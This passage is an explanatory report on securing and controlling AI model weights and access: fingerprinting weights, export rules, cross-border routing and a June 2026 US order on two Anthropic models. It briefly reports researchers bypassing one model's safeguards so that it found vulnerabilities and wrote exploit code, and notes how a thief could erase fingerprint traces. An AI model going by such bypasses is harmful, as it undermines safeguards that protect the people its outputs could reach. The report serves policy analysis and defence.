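Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, tried this on services that sold access to Meta's downloadable Llama models. Their test detected a typical alteration, such as compression, 77% of the time, using about ten answers per question. It found that 11 of 31 commercial services gave answers that didn't match Meta's published weights. Most of those 11 had presumably compressed or adjusted the model to save money.

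The test can miss a stolen copy because it is designed to detect differences, and a thief who fine-tunes or compresses the model creates some. A mismatch therefore doesn't rule out theft. The test is more useful for checking a licensee. The owner could send the bank's service a few hundred questions a month and would probably notice if the bank had replaced the licensed model with another.

### Reading a model's history from its weights

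If the suspect publishes the weights, much better evidence is available. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (November 2026), Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, used the published weights of eleven models by four Chinese companies, and of many others, to work out which kind of chip had created them. Developers seldom disclose this, according to Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, which audited 4,000 popular models.

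The method depends on how training starts, when software fills the model with random-looking numbers generated from a starting number called a *seed*. The same seed always produces the same sequences. PyTorch, the usual software, divides this work among the GPU's processing units, so the number of units affects which value lands where. Kasanmascheff's *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* gives DePue's simplified example, in which one of 48 workers fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but with 40 workers the same values land at positions 1, 41 and 81. Nvidia's older Hopper chips have 132 units, and its Blackwell chips have 148 or 152 depending on the version.

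Training changes most of these numbers but leaves a few unchanged. Models have rows of weights reserved for symbols that never appear in the training data, and those rows can keep their original values. Other weights keep a faint statistical resemblance to their original values. DePue searched about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip layout for ones that reproduced the unchanged values.

Six models released since April 2026 by DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group matched Blackwell chips, which need a US licence for export to China. Earlier models from the same companies matched Hopper chips. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, DePue ran PyTorch on a physical Blackwell chip and reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows bit for bit. A Hopper chip didn't reproduce them, and the rows no longer matched when the seed was changed by one. For Kimi K3, a rented Blackwell system reproduced all 13 rows he tested.

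The matches are very unlikely to be due to chance. Among 6 trillion attempts, DePue expected the best accidental match to be about 8 standard deviations above random variation, while the strongest results for the six models were 49 to 1,385 standard deviations above it. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware. That is a good result, but it would not be very surprising from a method that was wrong one time in ten.

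The match identifies the chip that created the starting values, but a developer could have moved the model to other hardware for training. The match does not show where the chip was, who owned it or whether anybody broke the law, and a Chinese company could have rented it abroad. AMD's MI300X can produce the same layout with half of its units switched off. DePue ruled that chip out completely only for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, though he considers it very unlikely for the other five.

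Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* reports that DePue said senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom he didn't name, had checked the results independently. As of mid-November, though, he had published his code with data for only some of the models, and no outside group had repeated all the tests on physical chips.

The seed matters more to a model owner than the chip. DePue found that Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same seed as Kimi K3, and suggests it may be the same model after more training. Another Moonshot model, Kimi K2.7-Code, has weights from the company's Hopper period with a small part that matches Blackwell. So the traces can survive further training and can show which parts came later. An owner who suspected that a published model was a modified copy of its own could check it for its own starting values, and wouldn't need to search for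 the seed because it already knows it. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) argues for judging models by this kind of lineage and inspection instead of by the publisher's nationality.

The method needs the model's file, so it can't be used on a stolen model that is available only through a website. Now that the method is public, a careful thief could overwrite the unused rows without affecting the model's answers, leaving only the fainter traces. It also can't reveal distillation, because a distilled model can start from its own random values.

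### What an owner can do after a leak

The owner's first job is to limit the leak to one model. It can stop renewing leases at the site that lost the weights, change the keys, remove the compromised software from its list of approved images and hold back the next version until it knows what happened. These steps don't disable the escaped copy, but the thief doesn't get updates, and the copy loses value as better models appear.

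European rules then require some owners to report the loss. Companies that sign the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. In its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories promise to send the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of learning of a serious security breach involving a model, including the theft of its weights. They also promise a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

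The promise binds the model's developer, and the five days start when the developer finds out. If the weights leaked from the Frankfurt bank, the bank might know weeks before the developer does. The licence should therefore require the bank to tell the developer within a day or so, and should set a higher penalty for hiding a leak than for one the bank reports.

A lawsuit works best against someone who has a contract with the model's owner. The owner could claim damages from the bank for failing to protect the file, even if it never found the employee responsible. It would have more trouble suing strangers who downloaded the copy. Lawyers disagree about whether copyright protects weights, since a training process rather than a human author produces the numbers, and trade secret law helps little once the secret is widely known. A fingerprint is most useful as evidence against a company that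 sells access to the stolen model and has enough assets to pay damages.

Owners can also ask websites to remove the file. Meta sent copyright notices after the LLaMA leak, but the weights had spread by BitTorrent, where people who download a file also pass it on, so no single site could take it down. With Miqu, Mensch only left a comment on its Hugging Face page suggesting that the person who posted it might consider giving credit.

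Once a usable copy escapes, the supply of chips is the main remaining limit on the harm. DePue estimates that a Blackwell GPU costs roughly $70,000, including its share of the surrounding system, so the 16 that one copy of Kimi K3 needs would cost about $1.1 million. A criminal gang could rent them for much less, and one instance would be enough for its own use.

If the stolen model were offered to the public and had a million users, with 1% of them waiting for an answer at any moment, the service would need about 40 instances, or 640 chips worth around $45 million. A government can find an operation of that size through its suppliers, its electricity bills and probably its landlord. The scarcity of chips therefore protects the owner's market more than it protects the public from a small group with a dangerous purpose.

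## Use across borders: exported weights, exported chips and remote access

A thief has to get a model's weights out of a building to use them elsewhere, but a customer on another continent can send a prompt over the internet and get text back while the weights and chips stay at the registered address. A provider can therefore obey every limit on copies and machines and still supply the model's abilities to any country with a network connection.

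### One building, many countries

Suppose the Frankfurt bank lets its Sydney office use its two licensed instances. Sydney is about 16,500 km away, so a signal in glass fibre needs at least 165 milliseconds to get there and back. The first word of each answer is delayed by that much, or perhaps twice that on a real network. The rest streams at the usual 20 tokens per second, because the chips don't need a reply from Sydney between words. Few users would notice the delay. A delay check would still place the chips near Frankfurt, and the key broker would still count two instances.

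A licence "for use in Germany only" therefore needs to cover users as well as machines. An owner that serves the model from its own cloud can apply a location limit to each user account. It has much less control when the model runs on the bank's premises. The approved software could refuse connections from outside the bank's network, but the bank runs that network, and a relay inside the building could make prompts from Sydney look local. The owner would have to rely on the contract and on whatever logs the bank agreed to share.

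### What a provider can learn about a user

Companies that host models can combine several checks on who is asking, and each of them establishes less than a rule about countries assumes.

| Check | What it establishes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Account details | The name and country the customer gave, or a legal identity if the provider demands documents | The customer lies, or shares the login |
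| Payment | The country of the bank that issued the card | Somebody else pays |
| Ownership | Who controls the company that signed up | Shareholders hide behind other companies, or the company changes hands |
| Network address | Roughly where the last machine to forward the request is | The user rents a server in a permitted country |
| Regional endpoint | Which of the provider's regions received the request | Anyone with a valid login can call it from abroad |

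The checks are more useful together. An account that lists Brazil as its country, pays with a Hong Kong card and connects from a server in Los Angeles is worth checking further, although it might belong to a Brazilian engineer who travels a lot.

Ownership checks matter most for companies, because a firm in a blocked country can open a subsidiary in a permitted one. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by firms from regions it doesn't serve, such as China. A provider needs company records to apply a rule like that, and some countries don't publish them.

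An *endpoint* is the internet address to which a customer's program sends its requests. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* says that each *workspace*, the customer's container for files, usage records and permissions, belongs to a single AWS region. Programs can reach a workspace only through that region's endpoint. A regional endpoint does not establish where the user is, because a program in Lagos with the right credentials can call the endpoint in Oregon.

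Intermediaries weaken all five checks. OpenRouter gives developers access to many companies' models through one account. According to a testimonial in Anthropic's *Claude on AWS*, OpenRouter controls its access to Claude with the same AWS credentials it uses for other services. When a developer in Vietnam sends Claude a question this way, Anthropic can check OpenRouter's identity, payment and network address, which will all be in order but don't describe the developer.

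Reselling model access is an ordinary business arrangement, and a provider can require a reseller by contract to apply the same country limits to its own customers. The provider then depends on the reseller's checks and, if the reseller's customer is building an app for other people, on that customer's checks too. Unauthorised resellers open accounts under borrowed identities to sell access in blocked countries, a method also used to get accounts for distillation. A provider might notice questions coming from one account in dozens of languages at all hours, but a legitimate reseller's account looks much the same.

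### How requests and copies move between regions

Where a hosted model runs can change from one request to the next. For example, a provider might run three instances in Frankfurt that each handle 256 answers at once, 768 in total. If 1,000 users are waiting for answers at 10 a.m. in Germany, the provider can make 232 of them queue, start a fourth instance, or send the extra requests to Virginia, where it is 4 a.m. and chips are idle.

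Starting another instance of a model the size of Kimi K3 takes 16 free chips and at least several minutes to copy the weights. Sending a request to Virginia adds at least 65 milliseconds. A provider that cares only about speed and cost will nearly always send the request instead of starting another instance. Software called a *load balancer* makes this choice thousands of times a second, and it also sends all of a region's requests elsewhere when that region fails.

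Providers handle slower changes in demand by starting or stopping copies of the model. *Autoscaling* software monitors queue length and chip use, and starts another copy if either stays above a set level for a few minutes. When demand falls, it shuts a copy down and frees the chips for other work. The number of copies in Germany might be six at noon and two at midnight. For a hosted service, a registry entry that lists an exact number of copies per site would be wrong most of the day, so it would be better to record a maximum for each region and have the provider log the changes.

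### Keeping a deployment in one country

Global routing is usually the default, so a customer that needs the computing to happen in one country has to ask for it. On Claude Platform on AWS, the workspace region and the *inference geography* are separate settings that are easy to confuse. Creating a workspace in AWS's Frankfurt region fixes the endpoint, while the inference geography determines which chips may process a request and can only be set to "US" or "global". With the global setting, a request to the Frankfurt workspace can go to any data centre that Anthropic operates.

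A program can set the geography for each request. If it doesn't, the service uses the workspace's default, or the global setting if there is no default. A program that omits the geography could therefore send a customer's data abroad. An administrator can prevent this by setting the default to the United States and restricting which geographies the workspace allows. For workspaces created before 18 September 2026, Anthropic may process requests and store data outside AWS.

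This works for an American customer, but a German customer can't use the platform to keep inference in Germany. It would need another service, such as Amazon Bedrock, where AWS runs the models, or a deployment on its own premises. Bedrock customers also have to check their settings carefully, because on Bedrock's older interface a prefix in the model's name, such as "us." or "global.", selects where requests may go.

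The contract has to cover what the settings leave open:

- whether the provider rejects requests or sends them abroad when the chosen region fails or fills up
- where logs, backups and automated safety checks run, and from which countries support staff can read them
- how much notice the customer gets before the provider changes subcontractors or routing
- what records the provider will produce to show where the work was done

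The last item takes some work from the customer too. AWS can log every inference request sent to Claude Platform on AWS, but only if the customer turns on this logging and pays for it. Customers also need to check their backup plans. Anthropic points out that a program can switch between its platform and Bedrock if one fails, but the program's requests can then leave the country if the second service has looser location settings.

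Under these restrictions, the customer can't use the idle chips in Virginia, so its users wait longer at busy times, and a regional failure stops the service until someone fixes the fault.

### Exported weights and control 4E091

Export controls treat model weights, chips and remote access differently. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations let the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence before anyone sends a controlled item abroad. In January 2025, the AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to the list of controlled items, under classification number 4E091.

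Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) describes a licence requirement for any user in any destination. A July 2026 article in the National Law Review adds that BIS would have presumed refusal outside a short list of allied countries. The requirement also applied to weights trained abroad if the data centre was built around American chips, so a developer in the Gulf with Nvidia hardware could have needed US permission to export its own model.

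Open-weight models were exempt from the licence requirement. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, explains that nobody can practically contain a model after its developer has published it. A little perversely, an owner would have needed a licence to ship encrypted weights to one bank in São Paulo but not to post the same weights on a public website.

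Nobody ever enforced 4E091. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, through a press release and an instruction to staff, but it did not change the text of the regulations. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the announcement was a rule that the administration should have submitted to Congress. The National Law Review warned in July that the control was still in the regulations and that Commerce could revive it without notice. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 deleted 4E091, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

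The deletion removed the one control written specifically for model weights, but American owners still can't assume they may send their weights anywhere. The government can write to an individual company and require it to get a licence, as it did in June 2026. It can also restrict weights through conditions on chip sales. When Commerce made it possible in January 2026 to sell Nvidia H200-class chips to China, it required cloud companies that received them to promise not to transfer model weights trained on them.

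American export law's treatment of encryption also suits a key broker. Since 2016, sending software or technology abroad with proper end-to-end encryption has not counted as an export, provided nobody deliberately stores it in Russia or an arms-embargoed country. Giving somebody the decryption key, knowing that it will expose the contents, can require the same licence as giving them the contents. If the government controlled weights again, the controls would probably apply when the broker released the key to the Frankfurt bank. An owner could then refuse a key to a site that had lost its licence, even if the encrypted file had been there for months.

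### Exported chips and rented computing

The November rule replaced the control on weights with controls on how chips are used after they leave the United States. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but apparently could rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose in the ranking of chip importers as data centres there served Chinese customers. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing limits.

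A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows gives covered companies access to more than 12 million units of *total processing performance* (TPP). A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule calculates a chip's performance as

*TPP* = 2 × *M* × *b*

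where *M* is the most multiply-and-add operations the chip can do in a second, in trillions, and *b* is the number of bits in each number it multiplies. An Nvidia H100 manages 494.75 trillion on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832. Dividing 12 million by that gives 757.96, so a data centre crosses the line with its 758th H100. The National Law Review calculates that it takes 334 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, or 223 of the B300.

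The threshold is high for anyone who only wants to run a model. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so 752 of them stay just under the threshold and could hold 47 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. If each copy wrote 256 answers at once, at 20 tokens per second per answer, they would produce about 21 billion tokens a day. Like ControlAI's proposed compute licence, the threshold is better suited to controlling training than use.

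An older control closes part of that gap. Since October 2023, suppliers have needed a licence to export advanced chips "for" a Chinese company. BIS now interprets this to include chips in any country if a Chinese company is the main remote user, with more than half of the data centre's computing power. A centre with 1,000 H100s could therefore rent no more than 500 to one Chinese company. A centre with 2,000 could rent out 757.

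BIS says the older control has always meant this, and it advises companies that read it more narrowly to report themselves. But WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier told companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to the regulations. BIS had also pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes that bill, which the House has passed, as an attempt to close a perceived "cloud loophole". A company challenging the November rule would probably start with BIS's earlier guidance and its support for the bill.

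Splitting the work among several sites doesn't avoid the threshold, because the rule counts networked data centres as a single pool. Access through an intermediary also counts, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight adds that the rule covers a data centre serving a non-Chinese customer if the supplier has reason to know that the customer is training models for a Chinese company or providing models to one. A start-up in Singapore that rents chips to run a model for a company in Shenzhen could therefore put its supplier over the threshold.

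Suppliers have to find this out before they sell. BIS expects a chip seller to obtain the foreign data centre's customer checks, including checks on whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control any of the customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a forbidden use unless the seller resolves the doubt before selling. These checks require far more information than a cloud company gets from a sign-up form.

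The obligation continues after delivery. If a data centre starts renting installed chips to covered companies above the threshold, whoever makes the change needs permission. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), operators that already serve such companies must get a licence within 90 days, which means by 17 February 2027. Companies that provide only space and power may also be affected. Legal advice on Mondaq, written before the rule, warned that operators outside the United States can be liable for restricted chips that their tenants bring in. The maximum civil penalty is about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

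The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes an exception for companies with American headquarters, whose suppliers must file reports instead. Chips used only for recommending products or content are exempt from the threshold rule if the company reports them.

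The rule covers exports and transfers within foreign countries, so it doesn't apply to data centres in the United States. It wouldn't stop a Chinese company that can't rent 800 H100s in Johor from renting them in Texas. The American government may worry less about this gap because it can watch American data centres much more easily.

### The June 2026 order

Before the November rule, which regulates machines, the Commerce Department tried in June to regulate models' answers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, both built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

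Researchers at Amazon then found prompts that got around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Reddie reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassey, told officials about the finding.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to two of its models. The order took effect immediately and covered foreign persons inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that it was disabling both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. A US official confirmed the letter the next day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access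 After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

Commerce made its first exemption on 26 June. A second letter allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. The letter didn't mention Fable 5. According to the law firm Mayer Brown, another developer released new models on the same day, but only to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) identifies the developer as OpenAI and the model as GPT-5.6.

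The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing it. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved American institutions for longer. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

The technical danger may have been small. Anthropic tested other models on the same material and found that several, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the one piece of exploit code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but others can check it fairly easily because the models tested included Anthropic's own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

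### Sorting users by nationality

The order required knowing whether a hosted model's users were foreign, which no check on them establishes. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations count as foreign any person who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and any company not incorporated there. Location checks would misclassify both a Canadian student on a visa in Boston, who is foreign even with an American bank card and network address, and an American tourist in Paris, who isn't foreign.

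Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company shut the model down completely because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". It could have asked users for passports or residence permits, but it put the number of people with access to the model in the hundreds of millions, and the order left no time to check them. Business accounts would have been harder to check, since an employer knows its staff's nationalities and the model's provider usually doesn't. Reddie suggests that shutting off everyone may also have served a political purpose. That is possible, but it is hard to see how anything less could have complied with the order that evening.

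The eventual solution avoided sorting individuals by nationality. The 26 June letter named organisations and covered their foreign employees, so Anthropic only had to recognise a customer, which any account system can do. The change Anthropic described for Fable 5 was an improved *classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. It stopped more than 99% of attempts to use the technique that the Amazon researchers had reported, whoever made them. Axios found it unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had changed to keep foreign nationals out.

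The November rule is easier to apply for the same reason. It depends on where a company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, so it covers a Chinese company's branch in Frankfurt but not a Chinese engineer at a German bank. Corporate ownership can be hard to trace, but a data centre has hundreds of customers to check rather than millions. Even so, Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to assess users' nationality.

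### Whether an answer is an export

The order also depended on a disputed reading of the law. BIS can tell a single company that a transaction needs a licence by sending it an "is informed" letter. Just Security notes that such letters normally concern particular customers or other parties, and that the breadth of this one was unprecedented. The letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in named countries such as China and Russia, yet it covered every foreign person.

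Giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export to that person's country. The regulations call this a *deemed export*, which requires a *release* of the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that a chatbot's answer isn't a release, because the user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code. It compares the answer to a compiled program, which a foreigner in the United States may receive even though a patient engineer could work backwards from it to something like the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make an answer a release.

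Commerce could reply that distillation extracts a model's abilities much more cheaply than engineers can reconstruct source code, so access to a model is closer to possession than access to ordinary software is. It could also adopt law professor Alan Rozenshtein's idea that some answers are themselves controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. This argument is better because the user does receive the answer. But it would justify controlling particular answers, and the letter controlled two whole models without naming any item that their answers might help develop.

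Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Mayer Brown thinks the narrower reading of the order is that the government wanted to control the two models' hacking abilities and was not claiming authority over AI models in general. If Commerce was claiming that broader authority, any American company selling AI over the internet could need a licence for its foreign users.

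### Licences that exclude a territory

Developers of open-weight models sometimes restrict use by location through licence terms alone. Meta's terms for the Llama 3.2 models that can read images, released in September 2024, grant no rights to people who live in the European Union or to companies with their main place of business there. Meta had said it was holding back such models because European regulation was unpredictable. The terms make an exception for end users of products that contain the models, so people in Munich may use an app that a Chicago company has built on one.

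The licence for HunyuanVideo, a model from the Chinese internet company Tencent, excludes the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, and forbids using even the model's output there. Showing a film in Seoul would breach the licence even if the film had been made lawfully with the model in Brazil.

Neither model's weights include a location check. A download page can ask users for their country or check their network address, but people can share copies, and the file works equally well in Munich and Chicago. To enforce the licence, Meta would have to learn that the Munich company was using the model and then decide that a lawsuit was worthwhile. The terms probably do more to limit the developer's legal exposure than to keep the model out of Europe. They also deter careful companies, whose lawyers read licences, but not others.

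### The dispute over a foreign off-switch

At a G7 lunch in June with Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, President Macron of France warned that if Washington could "turn off the switch" overnight, both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies that sell it would suffer, according to the National Law Review.

The security argument for a switch is strong for hosted models. An owner can withdraw a model from every user in an evening, without waiting for leases to expire or tracking down copies. If a newly released model turned out to help attackers break into power grids, a government would want that speed, because a slow public procedure would give the attackers weeks to use the model. Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe releases. It objected to the June order because of the process, which it wants to be transparent, fair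 and based on technical facts.

The June process was none of those things to an outsider. The letter was secret until Bloomberg published it. Other agencies didn't review the order, according to S&P Global (2026), which reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that it didn't need such a review. A foreign hospital or bank can't plan for a letter to someone else the way it can plan for a published rule with a notice period.

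The personal newsletter *Build for the Off Switch* argues that companies should treat the strongest hosted models like an interruptible electricity supply. It recommends that they keep using these models but design their software so that it can switch to another, and keep their own data, instructions and tests outside any one provider. It predicts that some firms will also run models on smaller clusters of their own, at a higher cost, to have control.

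Chinese open-weight models are the obvious ones to run. The National Law Review's July article reports that Chinese models handled about 61% of the tokens passing through OpenRouter in mid-2026, and that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads. These figures show that customers have alternatives, but they don't measure the effect of the June order, because developers who use OpenRouter are more willing than most to change models and low prices explain a good part of the shift to Chinese ones.

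Each customer that leaves for a downloadable model also makes the off switch less effective. An American provider can monitor a hosted model for cyberattacks and cut off an attacker, but nobody can do either to a model running on a private server. Supporters of strict control can answer that the switch only needs to cover the newest abilities. In May 2026, American government evaluators estimated that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading models. If a dangerous ability takes eight months to reach downloadable models, defenders can use that time to fix the software it would attack, and losing some customers may be acceptable.

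Users of a downloaded model also still depend on its developer and on chip suppliers. The developer can't recall the model but can stop publishing new versions, and the chips needed to run it come mostly from Nvidia, now with American conditions attached. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop leading models. Some national projects meant to escape that dependence, such as the United Arab Emirates' K2 Think and Singapore's SEA-LION, use the Chinese model Qwen as a base. Customers who run an American model on their own premises also remain dependent, because the model's owner has to keep renewing the lease.

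The June order did limited immediate damage because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days and customers could go back to the Anthropic model they had used the week before. Banks and hospitals would find it much harder to cope with an order against a model they had relied on for two years, with no older version to return to.
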